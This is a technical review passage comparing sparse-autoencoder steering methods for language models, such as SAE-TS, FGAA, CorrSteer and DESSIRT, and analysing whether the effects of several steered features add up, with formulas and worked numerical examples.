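SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), which Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, introduced, starts by measuring what steering vectors do to the generated text. For each vector, the model writes texts with and without steering. The researchers feed both sets back through the model and compute the difference in average feature activations:

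$$y=\mathbb E_{\text{steered}}[z]-\mathbb E_{\text{unsteered}}[z]$$

Adding a feature's direction can affect other features more than the feature itself. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a feature that was active on months following a day, as in "1st of January", increased the activation of features for the digits of years. Steering with another feature, active on "say", increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

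They measured $y$ for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. They scaled each vector so that it raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5 nats, then fitted a linear map from vectors $x$, rescaled to length 1, to their effects:

$$\hat y=xM+b$$

To target feature $j$, SAE-TS uses

$$s=\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|}-\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

and rescales the result to length 1. The column $M_j$ points in the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The bias $b$ contains the changes that the map predicts for any steering vector, and the second term pushes against them.

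The SAE-TS formula does not directly minimise the effects on other features. Suppose a steering vector $(x_1, x_2)$ is predicted to raise two features by $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$, with no bias term. To target the first feature, SAE-TS picks (1, 0), which raises the features by 2 and 1. Solving for an effect on the first feature alone gives (0.71, −0.71), which raises it by 1.41 and leaves the second unchanged.

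Chalnev and colleagues tried the second approach using the pseudoinverse of $M$, and it did much worse than SAE-TS, with an average score of 0.12 against 0.36. They suspect that $M_j$ already accounts for side effects, because a disruptive direction needed a smaller strength to reach the same loss and so appears in the data with smaller effects. The pseudoinverse also depends on thousands of small estimated effects, which may be too noisy to use.

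A language model rated completions for nine topics, such as weddings, anger and London, on the intended behaviour and on coherence, each from 0 to 1. The score is the product of the two ratings. With each method at its best strength on Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for a dense vector and 0.13 for a single decoder direction. For London, the scores were 0.54, 0.05 and 0.01.

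Part of the gain may be an artefact of the judge favouring proper nouns. Steering with the bias term alone filled the texts with them and raised the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72. But that is an increase of only an eighth, while the average score was two thirds higher than the dense vector's. On Gemma-2-9B the averages were closer (0.34, 0.25 and 0.22), and the dense vector won on four of the nine topics.

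The SAE for the 9B model had no feature that was active only on London, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Targeting this mixture scored 0.31, compared with 0.11 for steering with the three decoder directions themselves.

### Targeting several features automatically

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combine contrastive selection with the fitted map from SAE-TS. Their method, FGAA, takes two small sets of example sentences, such as ten expressing love and ten expressing hatred or indifference, and computes the differences $\Delta_i$. It sets the difference to zero for features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and for those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. It then keeps the $n_1$ largest positive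 differences and the $n_2$ largest negative ones. With the remaining values, scaled to sum to 1 in absolute value, as the target $\tau$, the steering vector is

$$v=\frac{M\tau}{\|M\tau\|}-\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

If $\tau$ contains a single feature, this is SAE-TS.

The filters leave a lot of noise. In the target for praise, a feature for sentence starters and transitional phrases had the largest value, ahead of the features for positive feedback and admiration, and a feature for mathematical notation had the fifth largest. FGAA still averaged 0.47 on the same nine topics in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.37 for SAE-TS in the new tests. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.40 and 0.35, and FGAA was the best method on only four topics.

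Negative features often made the results worse, so Soo and colleagues set $n_2$ to zero. The positive features for praise were fairly closely related, but the negative ones included crime, humour and possessive pronouns. Suppressing so many unrelated features may remove patterns the model needs to write coherent text.

The FGAA paper tried values of $n_1$ from 1 to 8 for each topic and used the best one. The final scores came from larger samples, but $n_1$ was chosen using the same topics and the same kind of rating, which gives FGAA an advantage over methods without this setting.

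### Correlation with success

For some tasks there is no obvious set of texts to contrast, but it is easy to check whether an answer is right. CorrSteer, from Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, lets the model answer many questions and records each feature's activation on the generated tokens, usually taking the maximum over the answer. It then ranks features by their correlation with the outcome $y$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

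$$r_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

Only features with positive correlations are selected. Each is weighted by its average activation on successful answers, and steering starts at the last prompt token.

CorrSteer's weights can be surprisingly large. Suppose a feature's activation averages 10 on correct answers and 9 on wrong ones. Contrastive weighting would give the feature a weight of 1, the difference between the two averages. CorrSteer would give it a weight of 10, and would add that to a feature whose activation is already about 10.

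Cho and colleagues compared three versions: the single best feature from any layer, the best feature from every layer, and that same set without the features that did not improve results on validation data. The table gives the accuracy or corresponding success rate on Gemma-2-2B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | One per layer, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
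| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

On MMLU, steering one feature per layer nearly matched fine-tuning, which reached 55.8%. Of the answers that changed, 21% became wrong under steering and 41% under fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the same steering method lowered the score by 14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs, so the score must have dropped sharply in at least one run.

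The gain on MMLU may come more from better answering of multiple-choice questions than from knowledge. Many of the selected features concerned structured output. The features chosen on MMLU also raised accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 19.7%, while those chosen on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to only 17.6%. Steering made almost no difference on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options.

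### Choosing features and weights together

Ranking features one by one ignores their overlap, so two features that do nearly the same thing can both rank near the top even though the second adds little. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) addresses this with DESSIRT, a method that chooses features and weights to minimise a single divergence.

DESSIRT describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active. If feature $i$ is active in a share $p_i$ of the target samples and a share $p_i^0$ of the starting samples, the JS divergence for that feature is

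$$j_i=H\Big(\frac{p_i+p_i^0}{2}\Big)-\tfrac12H(p_i)-\tfrac12H(p_i^0),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A feature that is active in 60% of the target samples and 20% of the starting samples contributes 0.086 nats to the total, $J$. Because $J$ is a sum over all features, it does not reflect which features tend to occur together.

The next step is to predict how steering would change $J$. Adding $v=\sum_i w_id_i$ changes the input to every feature's encoder, and Morise approximates the resulting change in how often each feature is active with a logistic curve. To second order, this gives

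$$J(w)\approx J(0)+t^\top w+\tfrac12\,w^\top Qw$$

The slope $t_i$ is the rate at which the divergence changes as $w_i$ increases from zero. $Q$ contains the curvature, and its off-diagonal entries account for the overlap between features. Both can be computed from the SAE's weights and the activation frequencies, without running the language model again.

For a given set $S$, the best weights are $w_S=-Q_{SS}^{-1}t_S$. To add a feature $j$, DESSIRT computes its remaining slope and curvature after allowing the weights in $S$ to readjust:

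$$e_j=t_j+Q_{jS}w_S,\qquad \kappa_j=Q_{jj}-Q_{jS}Q_{SS}^{-1}Q_{Sj}$$

The new feature would lower the divergence by $e_j^2/2\kappa_j$. The algorithm adds the feature with the largest reduction, recomputes all the weights and repeats.

Suppose three features each have a curvature of 1, and only features 1 and 2 overlap, with an entry of 0.6 in $Q$.

| Feature | Slope | Reduction on its own | Reduction after adding feature 1 |
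|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.50 | n/a |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A simple ranking would select features 1 and 2, but the greedy step selects 1 and 3 because feature 1 already produces most of the effect that feature 2 would.

The formula breaks down if $\kappa_j$ is negative, because the predicted divergence then falls without limit, and a very small positive $\kappa_j$ can produce a very large weight. Morise therefore uses the same kind of quadratic formula to estimate how far each candidate would move the model from a reference set of texts, and rejects any candidate whose estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Because the scale of the logistic curve is unknown, the method gives the direction of the steering vector but not its best length, which has to be found by trying several strengths.

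### The question-writing test

Morise tested DESSIRT by asking a model to write one question about a debate topic, without telling it what type of question to write. Steering had to produce the target type, which was one of seven, such as questions about causes or evidence. The vectors came from 10,000 to 16,000 example questions of each type. On 200 new topics, another language model classified each question by type and scored its fluency and format from 0 to 5.

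The table shows the share of questions of the intended type for Gemma-2-9B-IT, at the best setting that had a format score of at least 4.9. DESSIRT used 100 features. The version of SDCV tested here ranks features by their difference in average activation divided by their variance.

| Question type | DESSIRT, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
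| Criteria | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 0.950 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.640 | 0.755 | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.955 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 0.995 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.965 | 0.795 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

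The two steering methods are nearly tied at layer 20. DESSIRT is ahead at layer 31, but about three quarters of its lead comes from questions about scope. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SDCV did better only on scope (0.725 to 0.495), while DESSIRT had a large lead on evidence (0.850 to 0.490). Each DESSIRT result was also chosen from two budgets. The joint optimisation seems to help in some cases, but these results don't show a consistent advantage over a simpler ranking.

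It does select different features. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, a simpler version that uses only the slopes chose many features that were about equally common in safe and unsafe answers. Six of its top ten features were active mainly on conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", and only four on safety-related content or phrases that signal compliance or refusal.

### What each method needs

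| Method | Labels | Text the model must generate first | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDCV | Two sets of texts | None | Differences in average activation |
| SAE-TS | None, but someone must pick a target feature | Texts for 50,000 steering vectors | Fitted linear map |
| FGAA | About ten examples of each kind | None if a fitted map already exists | Activation differences, then the map |
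| CorrSteer | A score for every answer | Answers to the task | Average activation on successful answers |
| DESSIRT | Thousands of examples in the question test | None | SAE weights and activation frequencies |

None of these methods requires gradients through the language model. SAE-TS uses gradient descent only to fit its linear map. DESSIRT comes closest to using only the SAE's weights, since it uses the examples only to compute activation frequencies.

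SAE-TS requires by far the most computation. To measure the effects of one feature, Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 texts of 32 tokens each. At that rate, 50,000 steering vectors would take 1.4 billion tokens, and every layer needs its own map. But the map reflects how steering changes the text the model generates. DESSIRT predicts only how the features at the steered layer will respond, although Morise's later experiments trace the effect through subsequent layers.

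### One feature or many?

Comparing FGAA with SAE-TS is the fairest test of whether combining features helps, because both use the same map and their vectors have the same length before scaling. FGAA uses up to eight features and SAE-TS uses one, and FGAA's average score was 29% higher on Gemma-2-2B and 15% higher on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the gain comes from tuning the number of features, and some may come from choosing them automatically, since a person picked the single feature for SAE-TS.

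In CorrSteer, steering one feature per layer had a higher average score than steering one feature overall on six of the eight benchmarks, although the paper counts five. On two of the six, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't control for total steering strength. Steering one feature per layer makes about 25 additions to the residual stream instead of one, so stronger steering could explain both the gains on HarmBench and the collapse on GSM8K.

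A few features therefore seem to work better than one for broad concepts such as praise or love. There is no good evidence that hundreds or thousands work better still. In FGAA's tests, the gains for praise levelled off at roughly six to eleven features, and SDCV's results showed no clear trend between 1,000 and 10,000.

### Several attributes at once

A user may want text that is positive, about sport and formal. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, tried such combinations in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. For each attribute, they selected the 20 features that best separated two sets of texts, relative to the variation within each set. Features further down the ranking increasingly encoded related attributes as well. They then added all the changes in the SAE's code:

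$$z_j'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(z_j+\alpha\sum_{a:\,j\in S_a} r_a\,u_a(t)\,\Delta_j^{(a)}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_j^{(a)}$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activation for attribute $a$, $r_a$ balances the attributes, and $u_a(t)$ varies the strength over the refinement steps.

The balance is necessary because the same strength affects some attributes more than others. If topic needs a strength of 4 to reach a chosen level of control and sentiment needs 10, then $r_a$ is 0.4 for topic and 1 for sentiment. Adding this correction to the adaptive schedule improved text quality or left it about the same in 12 of 16 combinations of model and attributes. It lowered perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model) by 27 on average for the model DREAM, but raised it by 11 for the model SEDD.

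The schedule concentrates steering on the steps where an attribute forms. In the model MDLM, the topic features completed half of their growth within the first 2% of steps, while the sentiment features took 23%. If steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ has an effect of $s_t\alpha_t$ and adds $\tfrac12c_t\alpha_t^2$ of KL divergence, the total effect for a given total KL divergence is largest when $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $s_t/c_t$. For two steps with equal $c_t$ and with $s_t$ values of 3 and 1, this gives a 12% larger effect than equal strengths at the same total KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues can't observe $s_t$ or $c_t$, so they use the growth in feature activations as a substitute.

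When several attributes were combined, the adaptive schedule lowered average perplexity from 86 to 71 in MDLM and from 91 to 43 in SEDD, with about the same control over the attributes. It did not help in DREAM, where all the attributes form late. The schedule cannot be applied directly to models that write one token at a time, because they never revise earlier tokens, but the separate feature sets and the balancing could be.

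The feature sets barely overlapped. Across 42 pairs of attributes in different models and layers, the two attributes in a pair shared an average of 1.1 of their 20 features, and their combined directions had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.12. If every similarity were positive and equal to that average, three pushes of length 1 would add up to a length of 1.93, close to the 1.73 of perpendicular pushes. The worst pair was sentiment and formality, which shared three features and had a similarity of 0.73. Removing shared features from every pair lowered the average absolute similarity to 0.06 and the maximum to 0.15.

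Steering still changed attributes it was not supposed to affect. In MDLM, the classifier scores for these attributes shifted by up to 57 percentage points with constant steering and up to 33 with the adaptive schedule. Some of this is unavoidable because positive texts also tend to be more formal. The later layers can also mix directions that were nearly perpendicular when they were added.

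## Whether the effects of several features add up

Two edits $\alpha_1d_1$ and $\alpha_2d_2$ added at the same layer combine to exactly $\alpha_1d_1+\alpha_2d_2$. Their effects on the output may not add up, because the later layers and the softmax are nonlinear. When two features each work well alone, their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects, or much smaller.

Let $g$ be any response that we can measure, such as a word's logit or the accuracy on a test. The pairwise interaction is

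$$I=g(\text{both})-g(\text{first})-g(\text{second})+g(\text{neither})$$

If $I$ is zero, the second feature has the same effect whether or not the first is present. A positive $I$ means the features reinforce each other, and a negative $I$ means they overlap or conflict.

The softmax alone can produce an interaction. Suppose a word starts with log-odds of −3, and each of two features raises its log-odds by a fixed amount. The interaction in log-odds is zero, but the interaction in probability is not:

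| Rise per feature | Neither | One feature | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 | −0.42 |

The same two features seem to reinforce each other at the lower strength but seem redundant at the higher one. Any reported interaction therefore depends on the response and the strength.

### What the later layers add

Attention multiplies activations together, and products create interactions. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through the simplest case. If a later layer computes $a_1a_2$ and two edits change the factors by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the output changes by

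$$(a_1+\delta_1)(a_2+\delta_2)-a_1a_2=a_2\delta_1+a_1\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2$$

The last term is the interaction. It is missing from both separate effects and from any first-order estimate based on gradients. The paper's remedy is to apply the strongest edit first, then re-estimate the others with that edit in place.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a general formula for the interaction between one component of a model and the paths that bypass it. The same algebra applies to two steering vectors added at one layer:

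$$I=\alpha_1\alpha_2\,d_1^\top\bar H\,d_2$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, averaged over the parallelogram that the two edits span. If the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) in that region, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, doubling both strengths quadruples the interaction if $\bar H$ stays the same.

The formula does not include the cosine similarity of $d_1$ and $d_2$. For example, if $g$ is the product of the first two coordinates of $h$, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an interaction of $\alpha_1\alpha_2$. Perpendicular features don't overlap in the residual stream, but later layers can still combine them.

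With more than two features, every subset of two or more can have its own interaction, so 16 features can have 65,519 interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads with those from a different prompt lowered the right name's logit advantage by 3.68, which was less than the drop from replacing only the 26 heads of a known circuit.

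### Keeping and removing active features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well single effects predict joint ones for SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They then kept a subset $S$ of these and removed the rest:

$$h(S)=h-\sum_{i\notin S}z_i d_i$$

Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 features gives back the original $h$. The response $g(S)$ was usually a difference between two logits, such as those of the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each prompt, 384 of the 65,536 subsets were sampled.

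An additive model predicts the response as a constant plus one number for each feature kept:

$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

The first-order SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance that the best such model leaves unexplained when all subsets are equally likely:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1=\frac{\min_a\,\mathbb E\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)}$$

SAR₂ is the same quantity for a model that also has a term for every pair.

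Suppose there are only two features, and the response is 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The joint effect is 3 and the separate effects sum to 2, so the interaction is 1, and the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum. The variance of the four responses is 1.1875. The best additive model predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. SAR₁ is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.053.

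The residual is small because the fitted effect of each feature can differ from its effect measured alone. Each feature adds 1 when the other is absent and 2 when the other is present, and the model uses the average, 1.5. A low SAR₁ therefore means that some additive model fits well over all the subsets. Measuring each feature alone and adding up the results can still give the wrong total, which in this example would be 2 instead of 3.

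SAR₁ also depends on the direction of the interaction:

| Neither, first, second, both | Interaction | Joint effect ÷ sum | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.053 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Interactions of 1 and −1 produce the same squared error, but redundant features (an interaction of −1) produce less variance, so the error is a larger share of the variance.

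Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about the measure. The first breaks the residual down into interactions. With all subsets equally likely, the part that pairs can explain is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1-\mathrm{SAR}_2=\frac{1}{16\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}\sum_{i<j}\big(\mathbb E[I_{ij}]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb E[I_{ij}]$ is the interaction of features $i$ and $j$, averaged over which other features are present. In the example, this is $1/(16\times1.1875)$, which is again 0.053. If a third feature reverses the sign of an interaction, the average can be zero, and the effect then counts as a three-way interaction.

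The second theorem is about ranking two random subsets by their response. If each mistake is weighted by the squared difference in response, the best additive model's error is at most SAR₁. It may be far smaller. In the example with responses of 0, 1, 1 and 3, the additive model makes no ranking mistakes.

### How additive the features are

The main experiments tested six behaviours, including copying a name, subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), for a total of 18 settings. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance.

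These figures come from fairly late layers, and features at earlier layers were less additive. For factual recall in Mistral, SAR₁ was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. In eight of nine comparisons, SAR₁ was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest, which would be expected if having fewer layers left gives features less room to interact. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

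To test whether this additivity is special to SAE features, the researchers rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, which gave 16 new vectors with the same total. The SAE's own features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the values were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the rotated vectors. The rotation does not change the average squared length of what gets removed, so larger edits can't explain the gap. The gap was much smaller for comparing numbers in Mistral, where the values were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

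Adding pairwise terms improved predictions for new subsets in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients instead of 17, so its greater flexibility alone could explain the improvement. Ma and colleagues checked this by replacing its 120 pairwise terms with 120 random three-way terms, and the pairwise model predicted better in all 18 settings.

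### Adding features is a different experiment

Removing natural contributions keeps the activation fairly close to what the model computed for that prompt, because the features were already active and none exceeds its natural value. Steering often adds features that are inactive in the prompt, at strengths well above their natural range. Later layers may respond quite differently to such activations, and larger edits can also cause more interaction between features. Even among removals, halving the amount removed lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings.

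Ma and colleagues therefore ran a separate steering test on Llama-3.1 8B. They used 16 features from CorrSteer, which selects features whose activation correlates with correct answers, and kept the published steering strengths. They tried 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They then fitted the models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half. The table shows the results overall and for three of the 14 subjects.

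| Questions | Unexplained share, single effects | Unexplained share, with pairs | Rank agreement, single effects | Rank agreement, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Law | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The effects of single features explained only about a third of the variance in overall accuracy, compared with over 90% in the removal experiments. Adding features instead of removing them may not be the only reason for this gap. The 16 steering features were also at 16 different layers, from 12 to 30, so earlier edits could change the activations that later edits acted on.

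The test also measured accuracy instead of a logit difference. An answer counts as correct only if its letter has the highest logit, so it may take two features together to change an answer. Accuracy could therefore be far from additive even if the logits were exactly additive. The test is good evidence that we can't predict the best combination of CorrSteer features by adding up their separate gains in accuracy, but weak evidence about how much the features interact inside the model.

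The unexplained shares are also too high, because they include fitting error. Ma and colleagues split the error of a fitted model $\hat a$ into two parts:

$$\|g-\hat a\|^2=\|g-a^*\|^2+\|\hat a-a^*\|^2$$

where $a^*$ is the best possible model of that type. The first part is the true residual, and the second comes from estimating the coefficients from a limited sample. This explains the odd result for law. The best pairwise model can never be worse than the best additive one, yet the fitted pairwise model did worse on new combinations in five of the 14 subjects.

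As a rule of thumb, fitting $p$ coefficients to $n$ combinations by least squares multiplies the true residual by about $1+p/(n-p-1)$. With 512 combinations, this factor is 1.03 for the additive model and 1.37 for the pairwise one, so the true overall shares may be nearer 0.62 and 0.28. In the removal data, Ma and colleagues observed the 70% drop in the pairwise model's error that the rule predicts when $n$ increases from 160 to 256.

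Larger combinations seem to be harder to predict. In a smaller version of the steering test, the share that the effects of single features left unexplained was 0.26 for six features and 0.79 for twenty, though it did not rise at every step. A pairwise model of 100 features would have 5,051 coefficients, and fitting it would require measuring at least that many combinations.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

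In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found a strong interaction among three features of Qwen3-1.7B whose labels concern philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The cosine similarities between their directions were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. When the researchers subtracted any one of them with a strength of 500, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three, each at that strength, the instructions remained grammatical but lost their content, with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been.

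The combined vector was 1.91 times as long as each single one, so the damage could have come from its length alone. To check this, the researchers compared it with random directions at a strength of 1,000, which distorted the residual stream by about the same amount. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three features and 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. The random directions did a different kind of damage, reducing the variety of words by a third. In similar comparisons on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, feature directions also did more damage to unrelated tasks than random ones.

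Steering with several features can also work less well than steering with one of them. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single features corrected more unfaithful answers than all the selected features together. The paper attributes this to weak features in the larger set that are redundant or hinder the good ones.

### Interactions within the activation

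So far, the interactions have come from the layers after the edit. The activation itself may also represent a combination of concepts as something other than the sum of its parts. A standard SAE can't capture this, because its decoder only adds contributions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, extend the decoder with products of feature activations:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i d_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}z_iz_j\,q_{ij}+\dots$$

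Features $i$ and $j$ contribute the vector $q_{ij}$ only when both are active, and further terms cover triples. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" has an activation of 3, their vector is weighted by the product, 6, so doubling both activations quadruples the weight. In one GPT-2 Small example, this pair interacts on the word "Starbucks". To keep the number of parameters manageable, all pairs share 64 basic interaction directions, which adds only about 3% to the size of the SAE.

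The strength of the learned interactions was almost unrelated to how often the two features were active together ($r=0.06$), while the covariance of a standard SAE's feature activations correlated with that frequency at $r=0.82$. The interactions therefore aren't just a record of common word pairs. Most of them are hard to interpret, however. A language model rated 70,000 interactions on how well they matched a combination of the two concepts, and it gave only 12% a high score.

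Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering, on 27 combined concepts with 12 prompts each. Steering with PolySAE improved the target word's rank over no steering in 71% of the 324 cases, and beat a standard SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts. The vector they added was $d_i+d_j$, without $q_{ij}$, although they describe this as steering with interaction directions. The test is evidence that training with interaction terms produces better single directions, at least in GPT-2 Small. It is still unknown whether adding $q_{ij}$ would help.

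The score also depends on one chosen word per concept. For "Canada" and "oil", the target was "Keystone", and PolySAE produced "Keystone XL". The standard SAE produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

Combining concepts can also change which features are active. For example, putting "yellow" before "shovel" may switch off some of the features that are active on "shovel" alone. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by putting up to five compatible adjectives before a noun, in 200 sequences of prompts, and comparing the features active on the noun itself. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun alone, and more adjectives switched off more features. In synthetic data with known concepts, however, wide enough SAEs came close to activating the union of the individual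 concepts' features.

Bolik and colleagues considered whether interference between overlapping directions or the replacement of a general feature by a more specific one could explain the losses. Neither explanation seemed sufficient. SAEs designed to prevent such replacement showed about the same losses.

The percentages may exaggerate the change in meaning, because a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had encoder values near zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, so the model was not strongly suppressing them.

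The experiment suggests that combining the features found separately for "shovel" and "yellow" may give a different set from the one the model uses for a yellow shovel. It involved no steering, so it doesn't measure whether the features' effects add up.

### Conflicting reports on dense vectors

Researchers have been adding dense steering vectors together for longer than sparse ones, with mixed results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) merged vectors for several behaviours into one, and only myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the vectors at different places in the model worked better and reliably affected myopia and wealth-seeking.

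*PERSONA* (2026) reports that the effects of one pair of personality vectors added almost perfectly. The "inventive" vector alone gave an inventiveness score of 88.4, and the "nervous" vector alone gave a nervousness score of 45.6. With both vectors, the scores were 87.9 and 44.8. By contrast, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that using two vectors at once reduced trait expression by at least 15% under every method tried. Placing the vectors at different layers also tended to make the text less coherent, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result.

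A drop like this can occur even when the effects add. Suppose one vector raises a trait's score from 20 to 80, and a second vector, used alone, lowers it from 20 to 10. If the effects add, both vectors together give 70. The first vector seems to have lost strength, but $I$ is zero. Distinguishing this case from an interaction requires the score for every trait under all four conditions.

The worst result is in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Qwen3-8B could meet two strict constraints at once, such as a language and a word count. Contrastive activation addition succeeded in 1.6% of cases on one set of combinations and 0.5% on another, compared with 90.7% and 71.8% for written instructions. Even the successful answers scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality. The steering had evidently broken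 the model's output, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the effects of well-tuned vectors add up.

Some of the disagreement may come from the vectors themselves. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vectors for different traits vary considerably in length. Their cosine similarities at one layer ranged from −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" to 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". Suppose the "concise" vector has length 1 and the "expert" vector has length 3. The projection of their sum onto the "concise" direction is $1-0.45\times3=-0.35$, so the combined vector steers away from conciseness even before later layers process it.

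Rescaling the vectors and making them perpendicular would fix that problem. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making them perpendicular but acknowledges that some interference remains. We would expect this remaining interference from the interaction formula.

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness in four models, adding each at its own best layer. The average score was generally lower than when they asked the model for a brief answer in that language, and results varied widely between languages. They link this to a slight positive cosine similarity between the two vectors at late layers. However, they added both vectors at earlier layers, where the similarity was close to zero.

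The way they measured conciseness may be a simpler explanation. They counted how many fewer tokens an answer had than the baseline, and some languages need more tokens for the same content. If a language needs 30% more tokens than English, an answer with half the content of an English baseline is only 35% shorter. Its conciseness score falls from 0.50 to 0.35, even if the two vectors don't interact.

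## How to measure the divergence between steered and unsteered generations

Under teacher forcing, the steered and unsteered models process the same fixed text, so we can measure how much steering changes each next-token prediction. We can also let each model generate its own text, known as free-running generation, and measure how far apart the whole texts end up. This second measurement includes the effect on each prediction, plus everything that follows from the models processing different text.

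Researchers who compress models face the same problem. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), the original Qwen3-8B first writes an answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The compressed model then reads that answer, and the researchers record every position where its top choice differs. They avoid free-running generation here because one different token shifts the rest of the continuation, so they couldn't tell which later differences come from the compression and which from the new context. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) introduced two scores for compressed models, the share of tokens that differ and the position of the first differing token.

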